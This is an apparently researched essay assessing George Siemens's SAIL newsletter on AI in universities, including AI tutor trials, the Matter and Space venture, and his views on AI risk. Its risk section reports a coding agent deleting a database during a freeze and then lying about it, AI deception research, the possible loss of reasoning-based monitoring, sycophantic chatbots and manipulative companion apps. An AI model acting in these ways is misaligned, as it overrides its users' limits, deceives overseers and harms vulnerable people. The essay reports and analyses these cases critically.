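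Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They randomly selected one or two of the three grades in each school to use Khan Academy, a maths practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Students used it during remedial sessions they already attended, and the site matched exercises to each student's test results. Scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or by an estimated 0.14 for a student who took part throughout the second year. Khan Academy without an AI tutor produces similar gains, so the tutor may have added very little.

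Almost all of the students tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student sent it a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they had made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning; most were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. This is a serious problem for a model built on dialogue, because an agent can adapt to a student's confusion only if the student reveals it.

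These trials are a reason to keep some of the scepticism that Siemens and his co-authors wanted to set aside. Siemens could fairly answer that the trials added a tutor to an existing course, while he wants to redesign the whole system, but nobody has yet tested such a redesign in a comparable way.

### The case against university leaders

In the spring of 2023 Siemens wrote that he had met "exactly two leaders" who understood how consequential AI was. That November, in an issue excerpted by the education blogger DSC, he complained that universities were stuck in a "groundhog's day loop" of chatbots, faculty councils and lists of links. By January 2025 he had still not seen a leader attempt what he calls a systems solution, which redesigns an institution around what AI makes possible. A point solution, such as a chatbot for student questions, fixes one problem in the existing institution.

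After visiting several university systems in August 2025, Siemens reported that leaders and faculty knew change was coming but had no vision of where to go. He thought the delay was already harming students, because they often don't know what AI use their university allows or how to appeal against a wrongful accusation.

He was angriest about OpenAI's plan to make ChatGPT part of the core infrastructure of universities. In June he wrote that leaders would sign the licences with "NO understanding of the institutional agency they're handing over". He compared this to online programme managers, the companies that many universities hired to run their online degrees, often in return for a share of tuition fees. The comparison is a reasonable warning about dependence, but he doesn't examine the terms of any licence. Two weeks later he noted that OpenAI says it does not train its models on data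 from certain types of customer.

Most of this evidence comes from Siemens's own many meetings and visits. SAIL also contains contrary evidence. In February 2025 he quoted, without comment, a global study that found universities were "proactively addressing" generative AI.

Leaders could also reply that Siemens has no finished plan himself. He told Sarlin that he had not yet seen a model that universities everywhere could copy, and that universities are often slow on purpose because a bad decision can damage a student's life. He told Allison that anyone whose predictions prove right in three years will have been lucky. That view is hard to reconcile with blaming university presidents for lacking a clear picture of the future. His criticism is stronger against those who aren't experimenting at all.

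### Building AI products, and Matter and Space

Siemens's remedy is for universities to build AI products as well as buy them. He told Allison that all universities should do this, particularly those whose students AI companies tend to overlook. He also said that institutions acting together have enough money to make technology companies listen. Building their own products would also give universities more control over student data, and it has become easier because AI coding tools let people with little programming experience make simple software.

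A university that builds a tutor on top of GPT or Claude still depends on the company behind the model. Siemens wrote in June 2025 that his own team had at first struggled to get any attention or support from OpenAI. Money is another obstacle. The 2026 EDUCAUSE Review article praises the University of California San Diego for letting staff and students build freely, but also notes that the university has a supercomputer and that the gap between rich and poor institutions is widening. By then Siemens had softened his position somewhat. He still wanted universities to build, but told Sarlin that education start-ups would probably have the fastest effect, because many universities lack the skills in-house.

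Matter and Space, which he started with LeBlanc and Tanya Gamby, was his own attempt. The platform was meant to combine academic knowledge, skills for working with other people, and well-being. The team also tried smartwatches and other wearables to help students understand their study habits.

In May 2025 Siemens expected the first university and industry partners in September and international ones in 2026. On 17 September he wrote in SAIL that the first deployment would begin the following week with about eight universities, and a broader one would follow in "January 2024" (presumably a slip for January 2026). On 1 October he announced "MVP delivered", meaning a minimum viable product, the simplest version real users can try.

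LeBlanc left the venture that same month, according to his speaker biography, *Paul LeBlanc*, from the ASU+GSV Summit. Downes noted that by December the website redirected to SNHU. Siemens told Allison that the pilots had been promising, but he gave no results. He also said that SNHU had decided to take over the platform and use it internally. Gamby now leads that work. A project at one university seems to have replaced the wider rollout to other universities.

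Siemens therefore had a professional interest in the remedy he recommended, since he was developing an alternative to OpenAI while telling universities not to hand themselves over to it. The conflict is milder than it may sound, because he urged universities to build their own products, not simply to buy his, and he had wanted to overhaul universities long before the venture existed. But SAIL was not a disinterested source on whether such products would work.

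Siemens is open in SAIL about his involvement with Matter and Space, which he mentions often, but he says less about the money. In January 2025 he added a disclaimer when he recommended Hamel Husain, an AI engineer who was working with the team. He recommended Husain again in February without the disclaimer. He does not seem to say in SAIL whether he owned a share of the company. The information that SNHU was its only investor comes from the interview with Allison.

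### Does the model need a university?

Downes raised a more basic question in his response to "The AI Tsunami Is Here", an article by Gamby, David Kil, Rachel Koblic, LeBlanc, Mihnea Moldoveanu and Siemens. According to an excerpt posted by DSC, he found the framework reasonable overall but asked why adaptive content, multiple perspectives and self-directed learning need to happen in a university "as such", when society could offer all of this to everyone throughout their lives, with no barriers to entry.

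The question is awkward for Siemens, who ran an open course with Downes in 2008 on much the same principle. He has also conceded much of the point, telling Sarlin that people can now identify and meet their own learning needs without going through a faculty member or even an institution.

The 2026 article offers a partial answer, though it doesn't mention Downes. It argues that faculty can give students relationships, a community and an example of good judgement, none of which AI can provide. It cites research showing that one caring adult can make a real difference to a young person's life. That research is largely about children in difficult circumstances, and the adult could just as well be a coach or an employer. The article also argues that a degree still "opens doors". This is probably the more convincing reason for a student to enrol, but it has more to do with what employers recognise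 than with how people learn.

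## How does SAIL see the risks of AI?

Siemens has two main worries about AI. One is that people will lose control of very capable systems, and the other is what today's chatbots do to their users, particularly lonely ones. He raises the first in brief, alarmed comments. He gives the second more space, though still mostly a few sentences at a time. He does not seem to have set out a theory of how to keep AI under control, or a programme of regulation, in any issue.

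### Loss of control

At first Siemens worried more about who controlled AI than about whether it could be controlled. In February 2023 OpenAI published its thinking on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and acknowledged a risk of "drastic accidents". Siemens objected in SAIL's *Escalating Cognition, AI Lies, AGI, The Law is Coming for GAI* (2023) that such work should hardly be under "the watchful self-interest of a single company". In May, SAIL's *The vision can be realized* (2023) cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. Siemens wrote that people would do "likely not much" about it.

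Governments did start to act that autumn. On 27 October, in SAIL's *ELAI recordings, AI Safety, Near term AI/learning* (2023), Siemens listed new safety efforts by Google, OpenAI, the United Nations and the British government. He said little about them except that organisations were trying to get ahead of the risks and of regulation. A week later, in SAIL's *Broadening Learning, ELAI, Safetey, Regulation*, he covered the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries promised to cooperate on AI risks. He called it "theatre" because he expected every country's military and intelligence agencies to go on building AI behind the scenes. The objection is fair because nobody can check whether countries are keeping the promise, but that is also a reason to develop ways of checking.

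In the same issue he wrote that the AI researcher Andrew Ng "debunks" fear of AI as an attempt by big technology companies to hold back competitors. He showed little more interest in the subject in 2024. That May, SAIL's *Kendrick is winning, AI agents, Elections, AI & Nukes* (2024) linked to calls to ban killer robots. SAIL's *Data consortium, All of Life, Context Windows, GPT-4o, AI and Deception* (2024) quoted, without comment, a paper arguing that some AI systems had learned to deceive people.

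Siemens sounded more worried in 2025. In April, in SAIL's *Agents, Mental Health* (2025), he found Google's safety plan for AGI "a bit quaint", since a system that capable might easily get round it. On 3 May he linked to a talk by Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Siemens found it "slightly alarming (well, intensely terrifying)" that people so involved in developing AI, and with no obvious financial motive, were warning that humans might soon lose control. This answers Ng's suspicion about motives but doesn't explain how control would be lost. The prize-winners also disagree, as LeCun has long dismissed such fears.

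Bengio began to appear regularly in the newsletter. SAIL's *AI & Human Development, Pope, AI Tutors* (2025) includes another of his warnings, in which he compares AI development to driving up an unfamiliar mountain road in fog. Siemens was more guarded about Anthropic's safety post on Claude 4. In SAIL on 23 May, he summarised it as an announcement that the model might be getting more dangerous but the company wasn't sure, and added that "for now, a headline will do". He may have suspected that the post was partly publicity.

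Siemens wrote in SAIL on 20 June that safety work felt like "an eye dropper of water on a raging forest fire". He was introducing a UN brief that Bengio led on verifying frontier models (the most capable models of the day). It is plausible that safety work gets far less effort than AI development. The same issue mentions a claim, which Siemens half doubted, that Meta was offering AI researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. But he gives no figures for safety work, and the amount of effort alone doesn't show whether that work is adequate, because that also depends on how hard the problem is.

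The two incidents he discussed in July are better evidence. The first was the public misbehaviour of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. Siemens wrote in SAIL on 14 July that xAI's explanation showed "how fragile the system is", and that the future looked alarming if developers struggled to contain today's models. The incident shows that a company can release a chatbot to a huge audience without knowing how it will behave. It is weaker evidence of a permanent loss of control, because xAI could still step in.

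The second was closer to what Bengio fears. In SAIL's *AI as Statecraft, Agents (of course), Work* (2025), Siemens quoted a user of the coding service Replit who said that its agent had deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then hidden the deletion and lied about it. He wrote, "Growing pains. Or something worse." Backups and tighter permissions would limit the damage from such an agent, but they would not make it follow orders.

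In the same issue he linked to the most specific of SAIL's warnings, in which the major AI labs jointly said they could lose a way to monitor their models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of trouble, but later models may reason less openly.

On 1 September Siemens reported in SAIL that Hinton put the chance of AI eliminating humanity at 10–20%. Siemens joked, "Whew. I thought it was higher," which shouldn't be read as his own estimate. Hinton's proposed remedy was an AI that would care for people as a mother cares for her child. Siemens thought this "feels inadequate", like every other model of future relations between people and AI, but he didn't suggest a better one.

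### Flattery, companionship and persuasion

Siemens was thinking about AI as a companion for people before ChatGPT came out. In SAIL's *Dehumanizing, Robots Breaking Fingers, Mozilla* (2022), he wrote that everything people know about trust and social interaction would need updating once a "non-human cognitive agent" took part.

Siemens was unsure whether AI would help or harm lonely people. On 19 May 2023 he answered "Maybe" in SAIL to the question of whether AI could solve the loneliness crisis, and added that technology creates problems that only more technology can solve. This was an early use, and perhaps the origin, of the first of his five points of July 2025. Six days later, in SAIL's *We're not doing ok* (2023), he expected AI to "accelerate isolation and disconnection" and wanted universities to respond by paying more attention to developing the whole person.

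Siemens saw a clearer example of the harm in 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, made it so sycophantic that it told him he was probably the best person who had ever lived. OpenAI withdrew the update, and Siemens praised the company's explanation. The problem arises because developers train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer. People tend to prefer agreement, so the training can reward flattery at the expense of accuracy.

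A chatbot's flattery becomes dangerous when the user is unwell. Suppose a man who has barely slept for a week tells a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him coded messages by the way they put out their bins. A friend would probably question this, but a sycophantic chatbot tells him he is perceptive and helps him decode the next message, which gives him more evidence for his belief. In SAIL on 13 June, Siemens quoted a report that sycophantic chatbots were "worsening delusions", and he called such reports "terrifying for our future". He also blamed social media, dehumanising work and the collapse of social care, which he thought had already isolated many people. He gave no figure for how often chatbots worsen delusions.

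Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, raise a related problem, because a company that profits from attention has a reason to keep users talking. On 1 September Siemens linked to a study of how these apps manipulate people into staying when they say goodbye. An app might answer that it will be lonely, or that it was just about to share a secret, and most people feel rude walking away from a reply. "We're fish in a barrel," Siemens wrote. Two weeks later, in SAIL, he predicted that people would soon yearn for "the softer harms of social media".

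Other evidence on companionship is mixed. A study that Siemens quoted in SAIL in March 2025 found that people who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but this correlation may arise because lonely people talk to chatbots more. The president of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, who used to run a college, writes in a letter introducing the academy's *AI and Mental Health Care* that AI draws some students away from their peers, while many others report that it helps them practise dealing with people.

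Siemens takes a similarly divided view of AI therapy. In April 2025 he quoted research that found that specially adapted chatbots were a feasible way to offer personalised support at scale. In July he noted that experts say AI cannot be a therapist, but thought the many grateful posts on Reddit made the answer "more complicated". People a chatbot has helped are probably more likely to post there than people it has harmed, so the posts can't show how common either outcome is. In September he wrote that safeguards were needed and "don't exist yet", a slight overstatement, because the same issue mentions OpenAI's new efforts to help users in distress. According to *Toward Safer (and Sexier) Chatbots*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, Character.AI later restricted what teenagers could do on its companion service. OpenAI, facing a lawsuit that alleged ChatGPT had contributed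 to a teenager's suicide, changed how it responds to people in distress.

People can also use chatbots to deliberately change what others believe. On 3 May 2025 Siemens discussed an experiment in which researchers posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where users award a "delta" to an argument that changes their mind. The AI accounts earned more deltas per comment than other accounts did. Comments tailored to what the researchers had inferred about the reader did best, and ranked in the 99th percentile of all commenters. Tailoring helps because people find different arguments persuasive. A case for raising the minimum wage, for example, might stress fairness to one reader and staff turnover to another.

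Siemens concluded that AI persuades better than humans do and added, "Which means we're kinda screwed." The experiment alone doesn't support so broad a claim, because the other commenters had no particular reason to try hard and the researchers took down the summary that contained these figures. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a stricter test in which both the human persuaders and the people answering a quiz had incentives to do well. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still often more persuasive than the humans, whether it steered people towards right or wrong answers.

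### Attention and shared truth

Siemens opened the 28 June 2025 issue of SAIL with a bleaker and more general worry. He began with the economist Herbert Simon's remark that information consumes attention, and argued that online networks have weakened the institutions that used to stand between people and information, such as news organisations and government agencies. People now gather with those they already agree with, and events that would once have held their attention for months now hold it for only hours. He expected AI to speed up "the assault on human attention and meaning making". He didn't explain how, but his point about the falling cost of content suggests one way. When anyone can make a convincing video in minutes, people have much more to look at and less time to check any of it.

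This fits awkwardly with connectivism. Two weeks earlier, Siemens had answered "The Memory Paradox" by saying the network is intelligence. If networks reward agreement more than truth, a well-connected person can still be wrong about a great deal. SAIL's *Students, Life Coach, Agents* (2025) cites a survey of 301 experts, many of whom expected AI to damage human connection, deep thinking and mental health by 2035. These are expectations rather than measurements, but they closely match Siemens's own worries.

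### The study of "maladaptive use"

Siemens has a research project on some of these harms. On 1 September 2025 he announced a Gates Foundation grant to study "maladaptive use of AI in learning", with colleagues from Georgetown University, the University of Minnesota and the University of South Australia. He promised more details soon, but gave no results in the issues of 17 September and 1 October.

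He also didn't define "maladaptive use". In his announcement it covers learning, but the examples around it concern mental health. Other people's research gives some idea of what the term might mean for learning. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which students who wrote with AI improved their essay scores more than other students, but gained no more knowledge and did less to plan and evaluate their own work. In another study, pupils who used an LLM in structured lessons on writing strategies got better at both writing and managing their own learning. The paper concludes that the drawbacks come from how students use AI, which suggests that "maladaptive use" is worth studying.

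*Three Pathways of Student-AI Interaction* (2026) cites research linking repeated AI assistance to reduced "epistemic agency", roughly a person's control over their own thinking. Students who come to depend on AI may not notice the problem until an exam, because the work they hand in looks better than before.

### The "age of AI Rage"

In SAIL's *Banning AI, Regressing to Paper, Regulation* (January 2023), Siemens wrote that one aim of the newsletter was to find a "middle space of sanity" between overstatement and "equally loud naysayers". In June 2025 he wrote that the pushback against AI was more an emotional reaction than a sustained critique, that the people who want to accelerate AI were "equally irrational", and that the world was entering "the age of AI Rage". He said he would love a "rich, vigorous, counter conversation to AI hype".

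He doesn't do much to start one. Two weeks later his main comment on an article about the pushback was that one of the interviewees had recently published a book against AI. In September he described a group advising parents as "largely AI critical" and "currently promoting books", though he thought some of the advice was good. Authors do have books to sell, but Siemens had an AI product to launch, and neither motive shows that the argument is wrong.

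SAIL includes some of the critics' case. In November 2023 Siemens quoted an estimate that ChatGPT used 500 millilitres of water for every 5 to 50 prompts, and a report that Microsoft's data centres took about 6% of one Iowa district's water in one month. Those figures are old, but the objection that local communities bear the burden of a global product doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

Matt Crosslin challenged SAIL more directly when he criticised Siemens after the Matter and Space website disappeared. Crosslin argued that "we know what works in education: time, funding, nutrition, safety for all". Downes, who reported the remark, called it about as empty as a comment can get. It has more substance than that, because a college that spends its spare money on AI engineers cannot spend it on advisers or emergency grants, so it needs some reason to think the engineers will help students more.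 Siemens rarely compares the benefits of AI with those of other spending on students.

Public anger can also bring about changes that careful critique does not. People have used Grok to "undress" women and girls in images without their consent. According to a summary by SUNY New Paltz, Luiza Jarovsky, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that the global outcry pressed xAI into adding guardrails while formal enforcement lagged behind. But people have to see a harm before they can be angry about it, and a tutor that quietly makes students more dependent would probably not cause an outcry.

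### Alarm and adoption

Since at least February 2023, Siemens has feared losing control of AI, yet urged universities to adopt it faster. In one issue, he objected to leaving AGI to one company but also wrote that if he led a university he would sign up "in a heartbeat" for OpenAI's developer tools, at $264,000 a year. "Get in the game early and get in aggressively," he advised. In May 2023 he wrote that universities should be either panicking about AI or rushing to use it. In a short post about that issue, also titled *SAIL*, Downes called this "quite right" but rejected Siemens's further claim that AI is the only thing that matters.

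This is partly because Siemens doesn't think refusing AI is possible. "AI is inevitable," he wrote in April 2025. If so, a university that stays out doesn't affect whether AI spreads and loses any say in how it spreads. He came closest to stating this in SAIL later that month, when he cited a finding that companies owned 80% of AI supercomputers and that governments' share had fallen. He wrote that the movement of important research from universities into closed companies was one of his "primary motivations" for urging universities to build AI products.

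The two positions are compatible, because Siemens wants universities to adopt AI as builders out of distrust for the companies that would otherwise decide everything. But building products gives a university very little influence over the danger Bengio describes. A tutor that runs on a company's model doesn't make the model easier to control, and the fees help pay for the next model. Universities could do more about that danger by testing frontier models independently or by working on verification, as Bengio's UN brief does, but Siemens puts far more energy into asking them for products.

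His argument is much stronger for the harms to users. A university that builds its own tutor can design it to contradict students when they are wrong and to let them log off without urging them to stay. It can judge the tutor by what students learn rather than how long they talk to it. The university would still need to test all of this, because the tutor may inherit the underlying model's tendency to flatter users.
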